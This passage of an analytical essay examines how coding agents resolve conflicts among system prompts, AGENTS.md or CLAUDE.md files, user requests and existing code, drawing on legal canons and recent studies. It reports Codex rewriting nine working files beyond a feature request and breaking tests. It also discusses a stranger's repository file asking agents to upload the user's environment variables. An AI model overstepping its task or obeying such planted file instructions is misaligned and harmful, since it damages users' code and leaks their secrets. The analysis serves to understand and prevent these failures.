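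*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, by Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), found the opposite order of difficulty. Thirteen models kept an average of 45.2% of their conflict-free score when a user contradicted the system prompt, and 60.9% when a tool contradicted the user. GPT-5 kept more than 95% in every language, while Qwen3-30B kept about 20%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which kind of conflict is harder in general.

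Twelve of the thirteen models kept to the ranking better when the two instructions were in different languages, by an average of three percentage points across all the models. In most of the models examined closely, higher-ranked instructions were hardest for lower-ranked ones to override when they were written in English. A user who writes in Spanish to an agent with an English instruction file might therefore get different results than if they made the same request in English, although the study did not test instruction files.

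### Seeing the conflict and still getting it wrong

To find out why models fail, Kariyappa and Suh divided instruction following into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, working out which one prevails, and producing an answer that complies. They read the models' written reasoning to find the first step that went wrong. In one test, a system prompt banned the model from revealing the access code "noragrets", and a user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning mentioned the ban, but its answer still contained the code.

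In one test, Gemma 4 31B followed the system prompt less often when more conversation separated it from a conflicting user message. The system prompt required English, and a later message asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one unrelated exchange came between the two instructions, and in none when eight did. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, it answered correctly nearly every time. Instruction files may face a similar problem, since they appear near the start of sessions that can last for hours.

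Kariyappa and Suh's remedy uses this gap. A second pass of the same model checks either the input for conflicts or the draft answer for violations, and the model then corrects itself. The better of the two checks reduced failures on formatting rules by 81 to 99%, depending on the model. A harness could similarly check each new request against the instruction file, though this would add computation or delay.

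Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for the conflict inside the models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) and answering in plain prose, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user message. Eight open-weight models followed each requirement at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed it. When the two conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time.

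Putting a requirement in the system prompt seemed to reduce compliance in some models. Compared with a control that had both requirements in the user's message, moving one of them into the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B and lowered it by 29 in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no difference, possibly because its input format has no system role and adds that text to the user's message. Something similar may happen when a harness puts a file and a request in the same role, because the model can then tell them apart only by headings and wording.

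A simple linear classifier could predict which side would win from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B just before it began to answer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each outcome) was 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict, its phrasing and which side held which requirement. So the model's internal activity contains information about the outcome beyond those surface features, even though the model nearly always follows the user.

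The team also altered the activity to test whether it causes the choice, which prediction alone can't show. Adding a particular pattern partway through the network raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Adding the pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. The team tested these interventions on one small model and four conflicts about format and style, so it's unclear whether they would work on the much larger models behind coding agents.

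### How law ranks its texts

Before deciding which instruction takes priority, a coding agent should check whether it can follow both. If a system prompt asks for the relevant tests and AGENTS.md asks for the full suite, running the full suite satisfies both. The United States Constitution similarly makes federal law supreme over state law, but a court must first find that the two conflict. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules treated certain Florida avocados as mature, while California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil. Growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree a little longer, so the Supreme Court held that federal law did not displace the California rule.

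A lower rule can defeat the purpose of a higher one without contradicting its words. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the US Supreme Court set aside a Pennsylvania scheme for registering foreigners because it obstructed what Congress was trying to achieve, even though people could have complied with both the state and federal schemes. OpenAI's "letter and spirit" has a similar effect. Suppose a system prompt forbids publishing code without approval, and AGENTS.md says to finish with "make release". If that command uploads the package, the agent needs approval before running it, even though the line doesn't mention publishing.

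Contracts offer a closer parallel to a folder of instruction files, because a large contract may consist of dozens of documents by different authors. Drafters therefore include an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents in case they conflict. A long-standing clause in US federal contracts puts the schedule of supplies and prices first and the technical specifications last. Another, for construction, ranks the specifications above the drawings but treats work mentioned in only one of them as if it appeared in both, so an omission from one does not count as a conflict. By the same logic, a project's docstring rule still applies when a user asks for a new function without mentioning docstrings.

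An order-of-precedence clause also lets people resolve conflicts between documents without asking. In *Hensel Phelps v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court let a contractor rely on such a clause despite an obvious discrepancy between two documents. Without the clause, the contractor would normally have had to raise the discrepancy before bidding.

Maintainers can write one too:

```
If a request explicitly contradicts this file, follow the request,
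except for the rules under "Never".
If two AGENTS.md files conflict, follow the one nearest the code.
```

The exception separates limits from defaults, which a ranking of whole files can't do. Models will differ in whether they obey such a clause. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues worded system prompts to assert their authority, compliance rose by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and hardly at all in Llama 3.1 8B. A clause also can't give a file authority that its author lacks, so a stranger's file doesn't outrank the user even if it includes a clause saying that it does.

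### When the instructions have equal rank

For laws of the same rank, courts can prefer the specific provision to the general one, but they also traditionally prefer the later law to the earlier one, and these two rules can conflict. A 1934 statute gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 statute banned racial discrimination in federal employment generally. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the later, general statute had not repealed the earlier, specific one.

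A coding agent faces the same problem when a user writes "Rename customer_id to client_id everywhere" and AGENTS.md forbids editing existing files in the migrations folder. Migrations are scripts that record successive changes to a database's structure. Databases that have already run a script won't run it again, so editing an old one can leave copies of the database with different structures. The agent would edit the old scripts if it followed the rule that later instructions win, but would leave them alone if it followed the rule that specific instructions win.

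The agent should follow the specific rule here, because "everywhere" gives little sign that the user had the migrations in mind. It should rename the field in the rest of the code, write a new migration if the database needs one, and tell the user that it left the old scripts unchanged. If the user then replies "Change the old migrations too", that later instruction is as specific as the rule, so the agent should explain the risk and then follow it. "Skip the tests and commit" already names the step that the file requires, so the agent can treat it as a waiver even if the user has never read the file.

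Two contradictory lines in one file are harder to resolve, because they share an author and a role and may have been added in the same commit. OpenAI's rule that later instructions override earlier ones suits a conversation, where people change their minds, but the order of lines in a file may only reflect where someone found room for a new heading. Anthropic's constitution says that when an operator gives contradictory instructions, one more permissive and the other more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. That is sensible when a mistake could cause harm, but it doesn't help with two conflicting instructions about docstrings, where neither is more cautious.

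### A file from someone else's repository

The user can waive the test rule only if they have authority over it, as they do in a personal project where they are also the maintainer. But a user may download a stranger's library to fix a bug, and the harness then delivers the stranger's AGENTS.md in the user role. If the stranger had put the same rule in the README, it would have had the lowest rank, because the agent would have read it through a tool.

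This can happen even if the user never opens the stranger's project. Developers sometimes copy a library into a subfolder of their own repository, and the library's CLAUDE.md then loads like any other subfolder's. Users can exclude such files by path, but only if they know the files are there.

Claude Code restricts some of the ways a shared project could extend its influence. It asks for approval the first time a project's CLAUDE.md tries to import a file from outside the working folder. It skips this check for the user's personal file, except in some desktop sessions. A repository's own settings can't change whether Claude reads CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or both. But the import check doesn't cover ordinary sentences in the project's own file.

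Contract law has a useful rule that a reference to an outside document makes it part of the agreement only for the purpose specified. The Supreme Court held this in *Guerini Stone v. P.J. Carlin Construction* (1916), where a subcontract referred to the drawings and specifications of the main contract. The subcontractor had agreed to build according to the plans, but not to every other term between the main contractor and the government.

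A user who starts an agent in someone else's repository has accepted the instruction file only as a guide to working on that code the way the project expects. In agency law terms, the user is the principal, and the maintainer's rules count because the user presumably wants the agent to follow them. That includes rules about the formatter, build commands and tests, but not a line asking the agent to upload the user's environment variables "for debugging", because those often contain passwords and no sensible user would expect a coding guide to hand them over. A line telling agents to install an extra tool from an unfamiliar address is less clear-cut, so the agent should ask the user first.

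A user can have the agent skip the tests in a private copy, since this affects nobody else. If the user then wants to submit the change to the project, the maintainers decide whether to accept it, and the user can't waive their requirements. The agent should point out that the project requires a full test run and offer to do one. If the user still declines, the agent can prepare the pull request, but it must not tick a box that says the tests passed.

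## Claude Code's task list: an order and a ban in one prompt

Ranking sources doesn't help when one author writes two conflicting instructions into the same text. In February 2026, Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code required the model to "ALWAYS" use TodoWrite, a tool that keeps a to-do list for the session, and to "NEVER" use it when committing code or opening a pull request. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, found the contradiction in version 2.1.50 and rated it critical.

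The order and the ban each appear twice. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy of the prompt from 9 December 2025, shows how the order read about two months earlier. A passage on task management includes an instruction to use the to-do tools "VERY frequently", and a separate line begins "IMPORTANT: Always use the TodoWrite tool". The ban appears in the instructions for commits and in those for pull requests. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a collection that a script extracts from the published program, lists those instructions under the description of the command-line tool. The order and the ban therefore reach the model in different parts of its input, although Mason treats all of it as one system prompt.

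### How Arbiter finds conflicts

Mason split the 1,490-line text into 56 blocks and labelled each by the topics or tools it governs and by its force (mandate, prohibition, guidance or information). Five rules describe how two blocks can interfere, and under one, a mandate and a prohibition conflict if they govern the same thing. Checking every pairing against every rule would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 comparisons, so Arbiter uses the labels to discard pairs that can't interfere, which leaves 100 to 200. Simple code checks for repeated text and unclear priority markers, and a language model helps with the other rules.

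This part of the analysis produced 21 patterns, which Mason labelled by hand.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use TodoWrite; never use it when committing |
| Scope overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in a general section and in two tool descriptions |
| Priority ambiguity | 2 | General advice to run tool calls in parallel sits beside a fixed order of steps for commits |
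| Implicit dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the editing tools, while another rule bans editing files from the command line |

The four contradictions are one conflict counted four times, because each of the two orders clashes with each of the two bans. Most of the thirteen overlaps restate a rule in slightly different words, and Mason worries that someone will later edit one version and forget the others.

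The overlaps are also a reason to be careful with the canon against surplus words and the presumption of consistent usage. Several teams seem to have put the prompt together, so a repetition or a change of wording probably has no special meaning.

Mason also had ten language models read Claude Code's prompt one after another and note whatever seemed interesting, which gave 116 findings. The shorter prompts of Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, brought the total to 152. The corrected version of October 2026 withdraws much of the support for these findings. Nobody recorded a verdict on any individual finding, and the models couldn't confirm one another because Mason told each one not to repeat earlier findings, although he had originally said that human review and agreement between models guarded against invented ones. The instruction not to repeat findings also weakens the claim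 that different models notice different kinds of problem. Mason also ended the Codex and Gemini runs as soon as one model voted to stop, instead of waiting for three in a row.

None of this undermines the TodoWrite contradiction, which anyone can see in the prompt. Two other limits matter more here. Mason alone labelled the 21 patterns, which are both the result and the standard for judging the method, so there is no error rate. Mason also reports that a program could find 20 of the 21 without a language model, but the paper's text and table disagree about which pattern is the exception.

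Arbiter's other limit is that it analyses text, not behaviour. Mason defines a critical pattern as one "structurally guaranteed to cause incorrect behavior". A study of text alone can't establish such a guarantee, and the canons suggest there isn't one in this case.

### Applying the canons to TodoWrite

When two provisions seem to conflict, a court first tries to read them together. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, add a test and commit the result. The agent can put all three items on the list, mark the first two as done when it finishes them, commit without touching the list, and then mark the last one. In the ordinary sense, it has used TodoWrite throughout the conversation, but never while committing. "Always" can't mean "at every step" anyway, because under TodoWrite's own description, the model should skip the list for trivial tasks.

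This reading doesn't resolve the conflict if the user's whole request is "Commit these changes". Claude Code's instructions for a commit have enough steps to require a list under the tool's description, so the order and the ban both apply. The agent could write its list just before the first git command, but that would defeat the ban's purpose. A neighbouring line forbids running extra commands to explore the code, so the ban is presumably meant to keep commits quick.

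Under the next canon, a specific provision prevails over a general one. In *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), a bankrupt company wanted to auction its hotel without letting its lender bid the debt it was owed instead of cash. One clause of the bankruptcy code covered such sales and protected that kind of bidding, so the company relied on a broader clause. The Supreme Court held that the specific clause governed, explaining that courts resolve such contradictions by treating the specific provision as an exception to the general one.

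The order covers the whole session, while the ban covers only commits, which always happen within a session. Letting the ban prevail during commits leaves both instructions with some effect, because the order still governs the rest of the session, which is most of it. If the order prevailed instead, the ban would never apply.

Under the canon, the order to use TodoWrite is a general rule with an exception, so an agent that commits without a list has broken neither instruction. The capital letters in "ALWAYS" don't change this, because they add emphasis but don't make the order apply in more situations. Anthropic could have made the exception explicit by adding "except when committing or opening a pull request" to the order.

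The canon helps less when two rules overlap only partly. If one rule is "Never edit files in vendor/" and another is "Add a licence header to every Python file", both cover a Python file in vendor/. Whichever rule prevailed, the other would still apply to some files, so the agent would have to consider what the rules are for. Here the ban should probably prevail, because the folder holds other people's code.

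Preferring the more recent provision doesn't resolve the conflict over TodoWrite. Anthropic sends out the complete prompt with every release, so the two lines are issued together, like sections of a single act. Their order in the text is no better a guide. An old English rule favored the first of two contradictory clauses in a deed but the last in a will.

The final and most drastic canon applies when a legislature adopts two equally general provisions at the same time and they are truly irreconcilable. According to Scalia and Garner, neither provision then has any effect. The canon doesn't apply to TodoWrite's instructions, because one is more specific than the other.

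### The contract version

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of contract law, sets out similar preferences in section 203:

- (a) A reading that gives every term a reasonable, lawful and effective meaning is better than one that leaves a term without effect.
- (b) Express terms outweigh the parties' conduct under the contract, which outweighs their conduct under earlier contracts, which outweighs the custom of the trade.
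- (c) Specific and exact terms outweigh general language.
- (d) Terms that the parties negotiated or added separately outweigh standard terms.

Preferences (a) and (c) both favour the ban on TodoWrite. The other two don't favour either line, because Anthropic wrote both lines as standard text and neither is a matter of practice. The preferences in Section 203 are "generally applicable", so good evidence of what the parties meant can outweigh them.

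### What models did with the ban

A model may not reach the legal answer even when that answer is clear. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) gave four models the same prompt and used 22 test messages to check whether they followed particular blocks. On the message that tested the commit restrictions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score in English, while Gemini Flash 2.0 scored zero.

When Mason translated the prompt into Mandarin, Haiku's score on the same message fell from one to zero. Rewriting the restrictions as a list of settings, with TodoWrite under "Disabled", brought it back to one. The evidence is thin because each score rests on three trials of a single message, and the paper gives two different Mandarin scores for Gemini. If the result holds, at least one model could follow the exception in one wording and miss it in another with the same meaning.

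The position of the two lines may also work against the canon. Huang and colleagues' estimates, based on style rules, imply that models follow a rule in the system prompt over a contradictory rule in a tool description about 75% of the time. In Claude Code, that would favour the order over the ban. Mason presented the whole text as a system prompt, so the test can't show whether position or specificity would matter more in a real session.

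The conflict mostly no longer arises with newer models. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026) reports that TodoWrite is now off by default on Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and later models. According to Anthropic, newer models track multi-step work without a written list.

### Two folders for one component

The instruction file for inkline, a library of interface components, contains a conflict that the canons can't resolve. One line places components in `packages/ui/components`, but another, under the heading "How to create a new component", has the agent create the component's folder in `packages/components`.

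The example comes from *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, a study by dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (June 2026). They grouped advice from 14 articles and guides into six types of mistake to avoid in instruction files, then looked for these mistakes in the files of 100 popular projects. They used a small language model to find four of the types, including contradictions, and one of the researchers reviewed each case it flagged.

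The model flagged conflicting instructions in 28 files, and the reviewer confirmed 16, or 57%. For the other three types the model looked for, the reviewer confirmed between 82% and 94%. Contradictions are harder to identify, and a rule with an exception can easily look like one. The TodoWrite instructions conflict if read literally, but an audit that flagged them would misread their meaning. The true number of files with conflicts could be higher than 16, because nobody checked the files the model didn't flag.

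Thirteen of the sixteen files with a confirmed conflict had 200 lines or more, compared with 42 of all 100 files. This is unsurprising, since a file with *n* instructions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. Twenty instructions make 190 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. McMillan found that a longer file didn't make agents less likely to follow one simple rule, but length may still do harm because a longer file has more places where a contradiction can go unnoticed.

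The canons fail one after another on inkline's two lines:

- **Read them together.** An agent could obey both by creating the component twice, but the project would then have two copies to maintain. It could also suppose that old components belong in one folder and new ones in the other. Nothing in the two lines suggests such a split.
- **Prefer the specific.** The second line mentions new components, which makes it look narrower. But an agent chooses a component's folder when it creates the component, so both lines govern the same decision. In the notation above, *O* and *B* are the same set, and whichever line prevails leaves the other with nothing to do.
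- **Prefer the later.** Here too, a line's position in the file doesn't show when someone wrote it.
- **Give neither effect.** The component still has to go somewhere. The lines do agree on part of the answer, since both put it under `packages` in a folder called `components`, and the agent can keep that much.

### If the agent just picks one

Anthropic warns users that if two instructions contradict each other, whether in one file or in different files, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". An arbitrary choice can still be consistent. McMillan's agents added the required marker just as often when a second file banned comments. But the maintainer can't predict which instruction a model will follow, and another model may choose differently.

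Even a fairly steady preference would cause trouble for inkline. Suppose ten sessions each add one component, and in each of them the agent independently chooses the first folder with probability *q*. The chance that all ten components end up in the same folder is

*q*¹⁰ + (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

That chance is about 0.2% if *q* is 0.5, and only 35% if *q* is 0.9. Real sessions aren't independent, because an agent may look at where earlier components went and put new ones there too. Doing so would keep the library in one place, and a better method can build on it.

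### Evidence outside the text

A court that can't determine a contract's meaning from its words may look at how the parties have behaved. Under section 203(b), conduct ranks below express terms, so it can't override a clear term. But when two express terms contradict each other, conduct can show which one the parties were using. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to conduct is the repository, and the agent can list the two folders in a second.

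| What the agent finds | What probably follows |
|---|---|
| Only one of the folders exists | Use it; the other line is out of date or a slip |
| Both exist, but all recent components are in one | Use that one; the project has probably moved |
| Both are in regular use | Look for a difference in purpose, and ask if none appears |
| Neither exists | Find where the components are now, and ask before creating a new folder |

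The first row resembles what courts call a scrivener's error, an obvious slip in writing a text down, which they will correct when the intended meaning is clear. Here, one path doesn't exist and a nearly identical one contains all the components, which is very clear evidence of such a slip.

The build configuration may be better evidence than the folders. If the project packages and publishes only one folder, a component in the other would never reach users. The Git history may also show that someone moved the components in March and updated only one of the two lines, which would be a real basis for applying the "later" canon. Or it may show that a generator produced one line and a maintainer later added the other by hand. Under Section 203(d), the maintainer's line would then get more weight because someone chose it separately.

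Existing components can mislead if agents wrote them. Suppose an earlier agent followed the wrong line and put three components in the wrong folder. The next agent might take those three as proof that the line is right, although they are there only because of it. Components that predate the instruction file, or that people wrote, are safer evidence.

If the evidence still conflicts and a user is present, the agent should ask, since the answer takes one word. If nobody is available, it can use the more likely folder, because moving a new component later is usually easy. Either way, its summary should quote both lines and propose deleting one.

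### Can an agent notice a conflict that it resolves?

That advice depends on the agent noticing the contradiction. Mason argues that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot also detect it, because the judgment that lets a model work around contradictory instructions also keeps it from seeing the contradiction. On this view, something outside the agent has to check the instructions for conflicts.

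Resolving a conflict doesn't generally prevent a reader from describing it. Judges regularly describe a conflict between two provisions and resolve it in the same opinion. Evidence also suggests that models can recognise and report conflicts. Kariyappa and Suh's Gemma model nearly always recognised a conflict when asked, even where it failed to follow the right instruction. In an experiment on outdated instruction files, agents reported a conflict in 79 of 80 runs.

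Mason's own study also suggests that Claude can notice contradictions in a prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first of the ten models to read Claude Code's prompt, and Mason lists structural contradictions among the things it tended to notice. Anthropic relies on this ability in its prompt audit, in which Claude looks for contradictions.

Mason could fairly reply that reviewing a prompt is different from carrying out a task under it. But the claim would then depend on what the model is doing at the time, and the 79 runs would still count against it. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that an agent in the middle of a task may settle a conflict without mentioning it unless something prompts it to speak up. Similarly, the agents in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments almost never asked about missing details until the prompt mentioned asking.

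TodoWrite is a poor test of either claim because an agent that reports no conflict may have missed it or may have correctly read the ban as an exception. Similarly, a new employee told "always wear a badge" and "no badges near the machines" would treat the second rule as an exception to the first and wouldn't report a conflict to the manager.

Inkline's two lines would make a better test, because no reasonable reading removes the conflict. A researcher could put them in an instruction file, ask agents for a new component without mentioning contradictions, and count how many final summaries mention the second folder. The agents' written reasoning would help separate those that never noticed the conflict from those that noticed but didn't report it. The second group might need only one more line in the file: "If two instructions here conflict, say so in your summary."

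## A file that asks for print in a project that uses logging

The specimen AGENTS.md requires print() for progress messages, although every module in the project has since moved to logging. Here an instruction conflicts with the code, rather than with another instruction as in Inkline. An agent can treat the code as repository precedent, meaning a guide for how to write new code, or it can treat the print() line as an order that nobody has carried out yet.

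Xu and Wu tested this situation in 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as print or logging. The file required one convention, the existing code used the other, and the request mentioned neither. Across the projects, the file required each convention about as often as the existing code used it, so a model's own habits couldn't account for the result.

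Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project twice unchanged and twice with a one-sentence instruction added to the user's personal instruction file. The instruction was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. All 320 runs were unattended.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
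|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. With it, they followed the code in 91.4%. Claude Code usually noticed the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed four modules that use logging and other conventions which "go against CLAUDE.md", so it took the code to be at fault. It followed the file at least half the time except on how to handle money and configuration.

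Codex mostly followed AGENTS.md without comment, but in a quarter of its runs it also changed the existing code to match. Those 20 runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. In one project, Codex replaced a fixed set of named values called Column with plain strings, as the file required, and the tests could no longer import Column. In agency law's terms, rewriting nine working files is hardly incidental to adding a feature, even if AGENTS.md were up to date.

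### Why the written line prevails

Xu and Wu explain that "Use print() for progress messages" is grammatically a command, but it also records what the code looked like when someone wrote it. Once the code changes, the record is false, yet the line still reads as a command. The model receives the line as an instruction and the code only as tool output, so the outdated line takes priority over the current code.

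Agents followed the file even after noticing the conflict, and another instruction could reverse the outcome, as this explanation would predict. Claude Code's emphatic preamble can't be the main cause, because Codex, which has none, followed the file more often.

But rank may not be the whole explanation. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found the same behaviour in August, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They put ten coding rules in a file called STYLE.md and had the existing modules break either four or all ten of them. In 39 trials across two harnesses, agents followed STYLE.md on every contested decision, even when it required the worse practice, such as using floating-point numbers for money where the code used whole cents.

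The tasks told the agents to reread STYLE.md, so its text presumably reached the model through a tool, just as the code did. Being told to read the file may have led the agents to treat it as having the user's authority. Or agents may give more weight to a stated rule than to a pattern in the code. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open. A researcher could help settle it by putting the same line in CLAUDE.md for some runs and in the README for others.

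They also measured how a wrong standard affects agents' choices. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when STYLE.md agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no STYLE.md and only the code showed the better practice, and in none when STYLE.md required the worse one. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than keeping it. Deletion seems to be only a partial remedy, because agents guided by the code alone still missed its conventions most of the time.

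### Existing code as precedent

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that code had a much stronger influence in its experiments, which included 5,625 trials with four models. In most of them, an agent added an endpoint (an address at which a web service answers requests) to a small task-tracking service. The agent had to choose, for example, whether to return a task's ID as a number or a string, and the tests accepted both.

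With no existing endpoints to copy, the four models shared a default for each of six such choices and departed from it in one of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints did the opposite, the models followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. The task description told them to follow existing conventions, which may explain part of the difference from Mohammadi's 33%.

Whether an agent copies a coding style depends on where the style appears. Agents adopted the less usual option 96% of the time when three files for the same kind of data used it, but only 4% of the time when the three files dealt with a neighbouring kind of data. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a naming style in 11 of 15 runs when it appeared only in the file that lists tasks, and in none when it appeared in both of the other two task files. Nobody yet knows why the file that lists tasks mattered so much.

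Zhu and colleagues then wrote a rule that contradicted all six endpoints. Agents followed it and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs, compared with 38 of 60 when the task description contained a code snippet instead of a rule, and none when it contained neither. A rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md worked in all 60 runs of a separate test, and in 117 of 120 runs on four open-source projects. The snippet results are further evidence that an instruction's rank doesn't fully determine whether agents follow it. The snippet was in the user's own message, yet Sonnet 4.6 ignored it in all 15 runs that tested string IDs.

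The two studies agree, although existing code appears to prevail in one and lose in the other. Written instructions override existing code, which in turn overrides a model's habits. Zhu's rule stated that it took precedence over the existing code, while Xu and Wu's extra sentence gave precedence to the code. Agents nearly always followed whichever statement they were given.

The studies differ in how they score an agent that follows the written rule when the code contradicts it. Zhu and colleagues count this as a success because the rule expresses a new intention, while Xu and Wu treat it as following a stale file.

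### When the code is the old part

Suppose a team decides to replace print with logging, and a maintainer adds "Use logging for progress messages" to AGENTS.md while all forty modules still use print. The file now reflects the team's decision, and the code is out of date. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would use print in a forty-first module, which the team would then have to convert too.

Xu and Wu limit their study to outdated files, but the files were outdated only because the researchers decided they were, and they describe no project history from which an agent could have learned this. Since each convention appeared sometimes in the instruction file and sometimes in the existing code, some of the projects must have looked like the first day of a migration. The 90.1% is therefore not an error rate. In a real migration, Claude Code's behaviour would have been close to ideal, because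 it followed the new rule, left the old modules alone and reported the mismatch.

This objection is less serious for a user who adds the sentence to a personal file, since that user can remove it during a migration. But Xu and Wu also suggest that agent makers put the rule in the system prompt, where it would affect teams in the middle of a migration who had never seen the rule.

The sentence may also be too broad. Suppose AGENTS.md contains the rule "Never write customers' email addresses to the log", but three modules log them. The documentation and the code disagree, but the code is a privacy problem rather than a convention. Xu and Wu expect instructions on other matters, such as build commands, to still have an effect, but they tested only coding conventions.

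### How often the file is the stale part

A code-first rule would still be a sensible default if stale files were much more common than migrations. Xu and Wu cite several studies on staleness, but none of them establishes whether stale files are that much more common.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first commit. The figure comes from 196 company repositories with about 14 months of history, and includes files such as reusable commands. In dos Santos and colleagues' sample of 100 popular projects, 24 instruction files had only one commit, although all 24 projects had stayed active and two had more than 1,500 later commits. An unchanged file in an active project deserves suspicion but may still be accurate. Shanto and colleagues, who found only one recorded modification for 40.4%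 of the files they tracked, make the same point.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked directly for stale references, using a checker designed for README files to find names of functions, files and other code elements that existed when the instruction file was first committed but had since disappeared. The checker flagged at least one reference in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but only 1.27% of all the references it verified. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and found that 32 were stale. The checker also misses any name added to the file later, so the researchers treat the 23.0% as a sign that detection is feasible, not as a precise rate.

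This checker flags a line only when a name in it has disappeared from the code. A project that moves its messages to logging may well still use print somewhere else, and then the checker would miss the print line. None of these studies counts outdated conventions, so we don't know how common the problem in Xu and Wu's experiment is.

Outdated paths and commands are different because they fail when an agent uses them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real examples in 732 runs. One was a test command in pyflow, a code-analysis framework, that named a folder the developers had since moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the model's first check of its bug fix ran no tests, but the command looked successful because of how the model had shortened the output.

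The agents recovered from the stale command and fixed nearly every bug, but none corrected the instruction file, so the next session would hit the same problem. Sonnet needed about two more tool calls with the stale command than with a corrected one. Deleting the command didn't help, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Mohammadi's advice to delete outdated instructions therefore suits conventions better than commands.

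### Why old lines stay in the file

Developers keep adding lines to instruction files and rarely remove them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in the average file more than tripled. Older lines were less likely to be deleted than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if maintainers removed lines as they went stale.

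Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add a line, but removing one safely requires knowing why it is there. A maintainer who doesn't know would have to test the agent without it. Testing one line at a time isn't enough, because removing either of two lines may change nothing, while removing both changes the agent's behavior. Ten lines can be kept or removed in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

In the model, the chance that someone deletes a line at a given commit, when the line is *a* commits old, is roughly

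*h*(*a*) = *ρ*(*a*) × *s*(*a*),

where *ρ* is the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason for the line and *s* is the chance that the line is unnecessary. Chakrabarti assumes that *ρ* declines exponentially and estimates from the deletions that

*ρ*(*a*) = e^(−0.222*a*).

The chance of recovering the reason for an instruction halves about every three commits and falls to 11% after ten. On this estimate, maintainers would never delete about three quarters of all instructions individually. Most instructions that disappear do so when someone rewrites the whole file, which then starts growing again.

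The estimate infers forgetting from deletions rather than measuring it directly. An experiment in which models maintained prompts supports the estimate. After 51 rounds of revision, prompts without comments were about three times as long as the reference set of instructions, while prompts whose comments recorded the reason for each line were only 1.4% longer than the reference. Both kinds of prompt worked equally well.

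### Dating the line and the code

The concept of course of performance in contract law helps to separate a stale line from a migration. When a contract calls for repeated performance, and one party knows how the other is performing and could object but doesn't, that performance gets "great weight" in interpreting the agreement under section 202 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. In *Nanakuli Paving v. Shell Oil* (1981), a contract set the price of asphalt at Shell's posted price on delivery. Shell had twice delayed price increases for work the buyer had already bid on. A federal appeals court let a jury use those delays, along with the custom of the trade, to find that Shell had to delay an increase again.

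Only conduct after the agreement counts as performance under it. If maintainers replaced print with logging after someone wrote the print line, the new code shows how they have treated that line since. If the code is older than the line, it shows only what the project did before, which may be exactly what the line was meant to change. Two invented histories show the difference:

```
Stale line
  March    AGENTS.md gains "Use print() for progress messages"
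  July     commit "Replace print with logging everywhere"
  August   AGENTS.md gains a new build command

Migration
  March    every module uses print()
  July     AGENTS.md gains "Use logging for progress messages"
  August   two new modules use logging
```

The agent has to check when the print line last changed, rather than when the file did. In the stale example, AGENTS.md changed more recently than the code, but the print line didn't. The same thing happened in pyflow, whose developers edited their instruction file twice after moving the tests but left the old command in place. Git can show when each line last changed, but reformatting a file can reset those dates, and some copies of a project come without their history.

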